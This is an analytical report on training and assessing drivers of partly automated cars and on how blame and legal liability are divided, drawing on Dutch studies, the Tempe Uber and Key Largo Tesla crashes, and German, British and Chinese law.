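In September 2018, the Delft project invited 11 examiners from the Dutch licensing body CBR to a two-hour discussion. *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) describes what the examiners agreed and disagreed about.

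The examiners agreed that many drivers do not understand their assistance systems, but did not simply blame the drivers, since often nobody had taught them. The examiners could not identify anyone, from the developer to the seller, who was responsible for making sure that buyers understood their cars, and it was not the examiners' job either. This is a gap in active responsibility.

They had also encountered "automation surprise", in which a car does something its driver did not know it could do. For example, a driver leaves a busy motorway with adaptive cruise control still on. The slower vehicle she was following is no longer ahead of her, so the car accelerates on the exit road.

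The examiners doubted that ordinary drivers could learn to monitor automation for long periods. They monitor people for a living, and they described this as very demanding work that had taken extensive training. They recommended abolishing Levels 3 and 4 because, they argued, drivers have to do more monitoring as automation increases. But neither level requires the driver to watch the road, so the examiners' experience is better evidence against Level 2.

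They disagreed about how drivers should learn. Some thought that only repeated experience could teach a driver what to expect from a system whose decisions are opaque. Others wanted lessons first, so that drivers would not have to learn from dangerous mistakes. The researchers reconstructed the opinions of these 11 people from minutes and the lead author's memory.

Drivers may be able to learn ways of staying alert. A Research Outreach profile of Heikoop describes one of his simulator experiments, in which participants in one condition could do whatever they liked while watching the road. Half of them chose to look for red cars to stay attentive. In another of his experiments, talking tasks seemed to help against fatigue but not to ensure that drivers knew what was happening around them.

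### Does knowing more help?

In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether written information improves drivers' decisions. They showed 28 people videos of city driving in a simulator. Only one of the two groups had received a description of the car's functions and limits. Participants pressed a button when they thought the car could no longer cope. The information did not appear to help them decide correctly.

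The experiment had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the researchers later reported that a good score on a knowledge test did not predict how people used the automation. Mason and colleagues cite a more encouraging simulator study from 2021, in which drivers with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control reacted faster in several situations where it failed to respond. The results may be compatible, since it could be easier to react to a visible failure than to predict one.

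In a 2020 study, Boelhouwer and colleagues tested a digital tutor that taught people as they drove. They simulated a Level 2 car with five assistance systems and divided 38 people into two equal groups. One group read a brochure for ten minutes before driving. The other had the tutor, which explained each system aloud, projected pictures onto the windscreen and gave feedback afterwards. When a driver approached a difficult situation, such as fog, the tutor reminded her of a relevant system limit but never told her whether to take over.

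Two sessions without the tutor followed, although not everyone returned for the last one. The researchers' counts give roughly these shares of wrong decisions:

| Session | Automation on when unsafe, brochure group | Automation on when unsafe, tutor group | Automation off when safe, brochure group | Automation off when safe, tutor group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the tutor running | 28% | 14% | 40% | 35% |
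| Second, after a ten-minute break | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Third, after two weeks | 14% | 5% | 16% | 34% |

In the first session, the tutor halved the share of unsafe situations in which drivers relied on the car. On average, drivers with the tutor took over before the fog with 11.3 seconds left before a collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for drivers with the brochure, and they braked about half as hard. Part of this benefit probably came from the timely reminders rather than from learning.

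The later sessions test learning better, but their results are less clear. The tutor group still relied on the car in fewer unsafe situations, a difference that was statistically significant across the whole experiment but not in either later session alone. After two weeks, the tutor group also drove manually when it didn't need to about twice as often as the brochure group. Only 22 of the 38 participants returned for that session, so a few people could have changed the result. If the pattern is real, the trade-off is reasonable in a Level 2 car, because relying on the automation in an unsafe situation can be fatal, while unnecessary manual driving is an inconvenience.

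Practice speeds up takeovers more dependably. In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' second takeover was about one second faster than their first, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two road studies from 2023 in which drivers became faster over several rides. But what a driver learns may be quite specific. Heikoop and colleagues cite an experiment in which experience with adaptive cruise control helped drivers respond to a vehicle cutting in, but the benefit disappeared when the car also steered.

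Taking over quickly is also only part of the skill. In another road study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover request to return to watching the road ahead as much as in ordinary driving. A practice course that ended when the driver touched the wheel would miss most of this period.

### What a Level 3 driving test could measure

To find out what a test should assess, Bazilinskyy and colleagues had experienced CBR assessors, who train new examiners, act as standby drivers. In November 2024, each assessor sat behind a partition in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road. A hidden professional driver drove the car, while an experimenter pretended to be the automated system. The analysis covers eight assessors, who thought aloud during the drives. They received 88 takeover requests and took over another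 43 times on their own initiative.

The researchers propose that a candidate should be able to do four things:

- check mirrors, blind spots and the road ahead at once after a takeover request;
- look for the reason for the request, because avoiding a hazard calls for different driving from leaving the system's operational design domain;
- take over voluntarily when the car disrupts other traffic, for instance by leaving an unusually large gap;
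- confirm which mode the car is in after each change.

An examiner could observe all of these on the road. But the assessors' own difficulties suggest that the manufacturer could solve some of the problem. Several assessors could not work out why the car had prompted them to take over, even though they were watching carefully, and a better display could have shown them the reason.

The study is less convincing as a guide to how attentive a candidate should be. Most of the assessors kept monitoring the road although they were free to look away. One attributed this to his profession, and the request to think aloud probably encouraged it too. The researchers treat the assessors' behaviour as a standard for candidates, and suggest that people should first show they can actively supervise the automation, much as pilots have to master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots. This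 is a sensible foundation, but a test that failed candidates for looking away would assess them as Level 2 drivers, and would reveal little about whether they could return to driving after half an hour of reading.

The Dutch practical test lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether a candidate can supervise a car through a long, monotonous drive. Bazilinskyy and colleagues would therefore leave this mainly to training.

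### Who should do the teaching

Each of the main remedies misses some drivers:

| Remedy | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changed driving test | New drivers | People who already have a licence do not take it |
| Separate licence endorsement | Drivers who want to use a particular kind of automation | Somebody has to check it whenever another person borrows the car |
| Instruction at sale | Buyers who deal with a well-informed seller | It misses renters, borrowers and many used-car buyers |
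| Teaching by the car | Anyone who drives it | Drivers may ignore or dismiss the lessons |
| Manufacturer's duty to inform | Potentially every user | Supplying information does not ensure that anybody understands it |

Berends noted in a 2020 presentation that the Dutch driving test did not cover assistance systems. The Netherlands has since taken first steps towards assessing them. *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam* proposes a matrix that Dutch examiners could use to judge whether candidates use assistance systems safely, but this is not a legal requirement. In May 2026, Bazilinskyy and colleagues wrote that the CBR still needed to establish assessment criteria for Level 3. A separate endorsement along the lines of their pilot analogy also remains a proposal. SWOV thinks targeted training could be very helpful but reports that opinions are divided on whether the formal requirements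 should change.

China's standard GB 44721-2026 requires manufacturers to inform users, but it is not yet in force. In the United States, Mason and colleagues recommend that manufacturers provide short guides and that dealers give explanations, including for used cars.

Voluntary instruction may achieve little. In one survey, 88% of respondents said they would want to learn about a new car's systems when buying it. The researchers then showed 3,582 people a link to online lessons, but only 156 (4%) looked at any of the information. People who were told their own test score were less likely to click the link (6%) than those who received a neutral message (14%). Drivers may be more interested in lessons about a car they have just bought, but a regulator should not assume that they will seek them out.

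Lessons given by the car itself seem the most promising addition to an ordinary driving test, because they can reach someone who borrows the car and cover that exact model. So far, the only evidence for them is one small simulator study. They would have to be backed by a duty on manufacturers, since the car can teach only the limits that its manufacturer knows and is willing to disclose.

### When the car changes after the lesson

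Suppose a driver learns that her Level 2 car brakes for stationary vehicles at any speed below 110 km/h. After owners complain about false alarms, the manufacturer sends an update that lowers the limit to 90 km/h. What she learned is now false, so at 100 km/h she may wait for the car to brake, whereas a driver who had never heard of the feature would brake herself.

A driving test cannot solve this problem. Even without updates, it would struggle to cover every system. Heikoop and colleagues point out that Wikipedia alone listed 36 kinds of driver assistance in December 2019. A test can cover lasting principles, such as checking which mode the car is in and finding out what has changed, but drivers have to learn the details later. Boelhouwer and colleagues note that the maker could update an in-car tutor along with the automation, so that its lessons match the current version.

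If an update changes a function overnight, everyone who drives the car needs an explanation before relying on that function. A manufacturer could keep the function switched off until each driver had completed a short lesson. Drivers might still click through the lesson without reading it, so the car would have to test their understanding, perhaps with a question about what the car will do in a given situation.

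The Delft project aims for more than a single lesson. openresearch.amsterdam's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* describes meaningful human control as having designers, controllers and drivers who can and will "maintain sufficient understanding" of these systems. In 2020, however, Berends observed that official oversight was not set up for changes during a vehicle's lifetime.

### When manual skill fades

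Automation could also erode drivers' skills. Some of the Dutch examiners thought that drivers who no longer practised steering and braking would also lose the ability to perform harder manoeuvres, while others thought they would keep it. Heikoop and colleagues found long-standing warnings about skill loss in automated driving but no empirical research that tested them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues still treat the question as open and suggest that drivers may need periodic refreshers.

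Ordinary journeys may maintain some skills better than others. A commuter who drives herself to and from the motorway keeps practising steering, braking and judging gaps, but not putting down a book and dealing with a blocked lane at 100 km/h. As the automation improves, takeover requests become rarer, so she gets less practice at taking over, which she must still be able to do. Simulator sessions would help fill this gap, but Boelhouwer and colleagues consider such training expensive and time-consuming. Nobody yet knows how often a driver would need to repeat it.

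### Does a trained driver satisfy the tracing condition?

A driver can have the knowledge she needs, but passing a test does not establish that she has it. Her knowledge has to match the car's current software. Training that raises her score for understanding in the evaluation cascade may not change her moral awareness.

At Level 2, the tracing condition also requires a supervising driver to be able to stay attentive for as long as the automation is on, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues include a person's physical and cognitive capacities in the condition. Lessons can explain this duty, and drivers may already know it, as some of the Tesla users did, but there is little evidence that lessons can make an ordinary person good at staying attentive. A trained Level 2 driver may therefore meet the condition at the start of a journey but not an hour later.

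A standby driver is a more plausible candidate because her task is short and she can get better at it with practice. She still needs enough time to do it, and the car has to detect when she must take over. Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask designers to match the system to its users' abilities. If no realistic training would enable a driver to handle one of the car's limits, she cannot satisfy the tracing condition for that limit. Someone else must satisfy it, such as an engineer who knows about the limit and accepts responsibility for leaving it in the car.

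## Whether a supervising driver can fairly be held responsible

A driver who cannot satisfy the tracing condition may still be blamed when her car crashes. Whether she deserves it depends largely on why she failed to act. Blame is fair if she chose to watch a film, but much harder to justify if her attention faded after an hour of watching an empty road. Two American crashes, in Tempe and Key Largo, have left detailed public records of what the driver did, what the car did and what the company knew.

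### The argument against blaming the driver

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had a fair chance to prevent it.
2. A supervising driver has a fair chance only if she is attentive when the car fails, can recognise the failure and has time to act.
3. Long supervision often takes away her attention, and a sudden failure or takeover often leaves too little time.
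4. Drivers therefore often do not deserve blame for crashes that they failed to prevent.

The third premise rests on research into vigilance and takeovers, which shows that people supervise badly but doesn't show that they cannot supervise at all. Many of the drivers Wang and Zhou recorded braked or steered before the system switched off. We usually blame people less for failing at a hard task, but we don't excuse them completely. The evidence therefore supports reduced blame for many drivers and no blame for those who had no time to respond.

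Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone helps explain why drivers get blamed anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator was at the controls and had formal authority to intervene, while the people whose decisions limited what she could do are less visible and may have made those decisions years earlier. The idea applies only if the driver had little power to prevent the harm. Somebody has to establish that for each crash, so the idea alone does not show that any particular driver is innocent.

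Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a manufacturer's terms and conditions can make a driver responsible for limits that the company understands better than she does, which may include her own limits as a supervisor. She then accepts a duty without the information she needs to judge whether she can fulfil it.

If the manufacturer can predict that drivers will stop paying attention, it has to design for that as it does for rain, although drivers, unlike rain, make choices.

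### The case for blaming the driver

One reason to blame the driver is that she accepted the role. She received the car's instruction to keep watching, she switched the system on, and other road users depended on her to do her part. This reason is stronger for a trained operator who is paid to watch. But agreeing to do something does not make a person able to do it. Someone who promises to stay awake for three days is not to blame for falling asleep on the third, although she may be to blame for promising.

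A second reason is that she may have chosen to look away. Boredom makes a phone tempting, but a driver can usually still resist it. If she would have put the phone down had a police car pulled alongside, she could respond to a strong reason to watch the road, which is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. A driver whose mind has wandered without her noticing is different, because she cannot decide to pay attention until something makes her realise that she has stopped.

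She may also have made earlier choices that made a later failure likely, such as setting off after a sleepless night, hanging a weight on the steering wheel or ignoring a series of warnings. Even if she could not react at the moment of the crash, she could have chosen differently earlier.

### Can blame be traced back to switching the system on?

If switching on a Level 2 system is one of these earlier choices, every driver whose attention lapses is to blame for what follows. This reasoning is modelled on the case of the drunk driver, whose responsibility we trace back to the decision to drink. Tracing it back is justified because he could foresee that alcohol would impair his driving, could have taken a taxi, and had no right to impose the risk on others.

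The commuter in a Level 2 car also has an alternative, which is to drive the car herself. But she may not foresee that she will stop paying attention. The car gives her instructions to stay alert but no warning that people find this hard, and after a hundred uneventful journeys she may believe she does it well. It is also unclear whether she is imposing an unreasonable risk. She is using a legal product for its advertised purpose, and nobody has yet been able to calculate whether supervised cars crash more often per mile than the same cars driven by hand. For these reasons, switching the system on is not usually comparable to getting drunk before driving.

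The manufacturer may also be responsible. If using the system is reckless because people cannot supervise it for long, selling it for that use seems reckless too, and the manufacturer has far more evidence than any one driver about how drivers behave.

Whether a driver can fairly be held responsible depends partly on what she has learned about herself. If she has dozed off twice this month with the system on, she can foresee that it may happen again. If she falls asleep a third time and the car crashes, she can fairly be blamed because she chose to switch the system on, even though she was asleep when the car crashed.

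### The Tempe crash, second by second

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had designed the system to drive the whole test route, but relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence from the car's data and cameras:

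| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
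| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | She is now an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision with a bicycle and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
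| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. These times differ slightly from those Calvert and colleagues used in their analysis of the crash.

Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent the car from braking violently at false alarms, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

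An attentive operator would have had time to stop. The pedestrian was 350 feet (107 metres) away when the radar detected her, with nothing blocking the view. In a test four days later under the same lighting, a police officer in the same car could see a stand-in from 637 feet. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the police calculated that it could brake at an average of 9 m/s². With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver who noticed the pedestrian at least 2.6 seconds before impact could have stopped in time. The operator's last downward glance, from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact, spanned the whole period from the radar detection to the last chance to stop.

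The driver spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, and her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the data showed no interaction with it. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered the ban on phones, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode.

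The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or blame, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict on who deserved punishment.

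Investigators found that Uber had replaced two operators per car with one in the autumn of 2017, which let it run more cars. Uber knew that operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

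The crash had heavier consequences for the operator than for Uber. Uber suspended her and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company.

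The operator could have prevented the crash but chose to use her phone, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. Elish's concept fits the outcome better than it fits her conduct, because the operator alone faced criminal punishment for a failure that Uber had made much more likely.

On the Delft theory, tracking failed because neither the car nor the operator responded to the strongest possible reason to brake. This agrees with the NTSB, which criticised both the operator's inattention and Uber's handling of its software's limits. Tracing is less clear. The operator knew her duty, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor, so responsibility for using the phone can be traced to her. But tracing also requires the ability to stay attentive, and the NTSB described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". It is also hard to identify anyone at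 Uber who understood how much the design depended on her and accepted responsibility for that. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Unlike the Tempe operator, who was an employee in a test car, George McGee was an ordinary owner driving home. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts of his case before the trial and noted where the two sides disagreed.

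On 25 April 2019, McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

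The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor used its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

McGee had ample opportunity to prevent the crash. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. He also testified that he had known that he was responsible for driving safely with Autopilot on and that the car would not stop for signs. According to the plaintiffs, however, he believed it would stop for a parked car.

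His earlier conduct strengthens the case against him. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the final journey. Unlike the commuter, he could have foreseen the danger when he chose to switch the system on.

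The same record strengthens the case against Tesla, which had logged his misuse without significantly restricting his access. Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a county road. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court allowed a jury to consider whether this made the design defective. The other main theory was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers from the verdict that the jury accepted both theories.

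In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). These sums imply total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. McGee's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed, but he did not have to pay any of it because he was not a defendant.

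Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the injuries. The plaintiffs' own experts helped this argument by conceding that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. But one of them, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter safeguards from a later Tesla recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

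The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes their brief). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, listed the case as pending in August (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026), and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

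The jury found more than one failure here, and the Delft theory also implies more than one. Tracking failed because the car detected the hazards but did not change its behaviour. The car followed McGee's immediate intention to go faster, but not his wider aim of getting home safely or anyone's interest in protecting the people by the road.

The result for tracing is mixed. McGee understood that the car would not stop for the sign and accepted that stopping was his job, so he arguably met the condition for that limit, if he could stay attentive. If he believed that the car would stop for the Tahoe, he did not meet it for parked cars. Tesla was better placed to know the limits, but its instructions made him responsible, which is the division between understanding and responsibility that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe. The verdict does not confirm their theory, because the jurors were applying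 Florida law on defective products and did not have to decide whether any one person had both.

### Control in cars already on sale

Calvert and Zgonnikov's *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government discussed whether ordinary drivers have meaningful control of automated cars. The experts broadly agreed that drivers' control of Level 2 and Level 3 cars is often not meaningful, because the task does not match drivers' abilities or their understanding of the car. They also thought that current systems often lack an adequate backup for when the driver fails.

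This is informed opinion rather than a measurement of how often drivers lack control, and Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the workshop's statements are not necessarily their own views. The paper is also more convincing about Level 2 than Level 3, because it says Level 3 drivers must remain vigilant at all times, which is true only of supervising drivers. Blaming a standby driver for reading before a takeover request would be unfair, because her role allows it.

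Like the Delft philosophers, the experts distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility. They worried that the underlying problem may persist even after a rule names the driver as accountable. They also pointed out that unclear responsibility can complicate the inquiry after a crash and can also cause the crash, because the driver may be relying on the car while the car is designed to rely on the driver. Something like this happened in the Tempe crash.

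The proposals would spread the work of prevention more widely. Drivers would take regular assessments instead of a single test, and authorities would certify software updates as well as new cars. This could make it fairer to blame a driver who still failed, since she would have been better prepared and had a safer car.

### Does sharing responsibility let everyone escape?

The natural conclusion from both crashes is that the driver and the company share responsibility. Outlook Business' *Tesla Asks Judge to Overturn $243m Autopilot Verdict* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, described the *Benavides* verdict as one of shared responsibility. The objection is that when several parties are responsible, each can blame the others. The driver blames the design, the manufacturer blames the driver, and the regulator says it approved neither the software nor the driver's behaviour.

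This worry partly comes from treating blame as a fixed total to be divided. A jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100 because they divide a sum of money, but moral blame has no fixed total. If two nurses must each check a dose and both skip the check, neither can excuse herself by pointing to the other. Likewise, Uber supervised the Tempe operator poorly, but that did not force her to use her phone, and her choice to use it does not excuse Uber.

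The *Benavides* verdict shows that a court can find the driver mainly at fault and still hold the manufacturer responsible. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contrasts the 67% of the fault assigned to the driver, McGee, with the size of the punitive award, and argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Whether it was depends on what Tesla knew and did. McGee's larger share of the fault cannot settle the question, because a company can behave reprehensibly even when a driver behaves worse.

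The objection is more serious when nobody had a definite duty. The Dutch driving examiners, for example, could not name anyone who had to make sure that buyers understood their cars. If a buyer crashes because she didn't understand her car, the seller, the manufacturer and the licensing body can each truthfully say that teaching her was not their job. Somebody has to assign these duties before a crash, because investigators cannot make up for their absence afterwards by dividing the blame. The duties also have to be specific enough to check. For example, they could specify who reviews the recordings of inattentive drivers and after how many warnings the car must refuse to switch the system on.

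Even when duties are clear, some crashes will happen for which nobody deserves much blame. A driver might keep her hands on the wheel and her phone in her bag, then miss a stopped lorry because her mind wandered after an hour. If the manufacturer had also taken every reasonable precaution, punishing either would be hard to justify. Santoni de Sio and colleagues warn that gaps in responsibility can leave victims with a legitimate grievance. Victims of such a crash would still have a strong claim to compensation, but the law can provide it without finding anyone to blame.

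## How law divides responsibility between driver and manufacturer

A crash can raise three legal questions: whether anyone committed a traffic offence, such as speeding; who must compensate the victims; and whether anyone committed a serious crime, such as causing a death. Different parties may be responsible for each, and in a Level 3 car responsibility can shift several times during one trip. Germany, Britain and China divide these responsibilities differently.

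At Level 2, the person behind the wheel remains the driver throughout. In an evaluation of its 2017 rules, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government notes that looking away in a car with only driver assistance can still count as negligence. In China, a former prosecutor told 法治日报 (Legal Daily) that if a Level 2 system runs a red light, the driver receives the fine and the penalty points, and that current law provides no way to pass them to the manufacturer.

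### Which rules are in force

Only the German rules fully apply today. Germany's Road Traffic Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), has included Level 3 provisions since 2017. The official site Gesetze im Internet publishes the Act as amended to May 2026.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but the official text marks both the scheme for authorising cars and the driver's immunity as "prospective", meaning that no driver can claim the immunity until the government brings these provisions into force. The Act was still not fully implemented in early September 2026, according to Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* (2026).

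China's legislature first considered a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026 and invited comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Legal Daily still described it as a draft on 28 November, and there is no sign that it had passed by early December. Meanwhile, a 2023 notice governs China's pilot schemes. Yicai reports that the notice makes the organisation using the vehicles mainly responsible for accidents and requires at least 5 million yuan of insurance for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

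The table shows who would answer for a traffic offence at each stage of a trip in a Level 3 car:

| Stage | Germany | Britain, once the Act is in force | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| The car is driving | Driver, if she was at fault | The company behind the car, through regulatory penalties | Manufacturer or importer |
| After a takeover request | Driver, if she delays without good reason | The company until the transition period ends, then possibly the driver | Manufacturer or importer while the system stays on |
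| After she takes over | Driver | Driver, except for what the car caused | Driver |

### Before activation

While the commuter drives to the motorway, the law in all three countries treats her as an ordinary driver. If she speeds or hits a cyclist, the usual rules on fines, compensation and crimes apply.

The legal systems first differ at activation, over who must prevent the automation from running where it does not work. In Germany, the driver may use the automation only as intended, so she may not use a motorway system on a country road. The car must alert her to misuse, but the Road Traffic Act does not require it to block activation. The Chinese *Draft Revision*, in an unofficial English translation, requires manufacturers and importers to ensure that the system cannot be activated outside its operational design domain. This places the duty on the party best able to prevent the harm,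 since a manufacturer can build the block once, whereas every driver would have to learn and remember the limits.

In Britain, a system's authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances it may be used, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. A driver loses her immunity outside those limits if she deliberately tampered with the car to make the system run there, or knew that somebody else had. She does not lose it merely because the car wrongly let her switch the system on.

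### While the car drives

The Road Traffic Act treats anyone who activates the automation as the driver, even though she is not steering. She may turn away from the traffic, for example to read, but she must stay alert enough to take over at any time, so she may not sleep. She must also take over without a request if she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

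If a car speeds under Level 3 automation while the driver is reading, there may be nobody to fine. The driver was allowed to look away and may have had no reason to notice the speeding, and the Level 3 provisions do not transfer the offence to the manufacturer. For the same reasons, there may be nobody to convict of a crime that requires negligence.

British law uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in the car and able to take control but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, and this protection covers serious crimes as well as speeding. It does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed can still be an offence. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat keeps a driver's legal duties but appears to lose the immunity for what the car does from then on.

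Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, which can correct the software in every car. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists possible sanctions against it, including fines, orders to put things right and suspension, as well as criminal liability where false safety information leads to death or serious injury.

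A drawback of the British immunity is that it appears to protect the commuter even if she sees the car heading for a pedestrian in time to brake, but does nothing because the car has not issued a takeover request. German law would be more likely to hold her responsible, because she had seen that something was wrong.

Draft revisions to China's road safety law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while automated driving is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026). This provision concerns violations that the police handle, and does not determine who compensates victims or who is guilty of a crime. It is therefore narrower than the common summary that the carmaker becomes responsible once the system is on.

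### Who pays the victims

Under German law, a car's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate victims for injuries and damage regardless of who was driving and without having been at fault. A software error is no excuse. The driver is liable too unless she proves that she took proper care. A victim can claim directly from the insurer. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains these rules and adds that the maximum compensation for injuries caused by automated driving is €10 million, twice the ordinary limit.

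This protects victims well but makes someone who could not have prevented a software error pay first. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but such claims often fail because the insurer cannot prove what went wrong. The manufacturer may then pay nothing for a fault that only it could have corrected.

Britain also relies on insurers to compensate victims of crashes involving automated vehicles, a role that an earlier Act confirmed in 2018, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

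The Chinese draft keeps compensation based largely on fault. Compulsory insurance pays first, and in a crash between two cars, the party at fault pays the rest. If a Level 3 car hits another car while its driver is lawfully reading, she may not be at fault, and the draft does not specify whether a software error counts as fault. The other driver might have to prove that the Level 3 car was defective to recover the remaining losses. Pedestrians have more protection, because the motor vehicle's side pays if the pedestrian was not at fault.

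### After a takeover request

Suppose the car issues a takeover request and hits a stationary vehicle 4 seconds later, while the commuter is still putting down her book.

German law does not specify how many seconds a driver has to take over. The car must warn her with "sufficient" time in reserve, and she must take over without undue delay. The consumer federation vzbv objected to this vagueness in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), while the law was still a bill. A court would have to decide afterwards whether 4 seconds was too slow. The driver could reasonably argue that it was not, since drivers in experiments needed most of that time, on average, just to begin taking over. If she had been asleep, however, she would already have broken her duty to stay alert, and a court could trace her responsibility back to that failure, much as the Delft theory does.

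Britain sets in advance the point at which responsibility passes back to the driver. The takeover request, or "transition demand", starts a transition period, and the driver remains immune until it ends. If the period is 10 seconds, the driver is still immune at 4 seconds, however slowly they respond. The company therefore stays responsible during the seconds in which few drivers could help.

At 12 seconds her immunity has ended, but prosecutors would still have to prove an offence. That should be easier if she chose to keep reading than if she had fainted. The law judges her behaviour as a driver's, but does not attribute the car's movements to her. However, her immunity still applies if the harm resulted from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.

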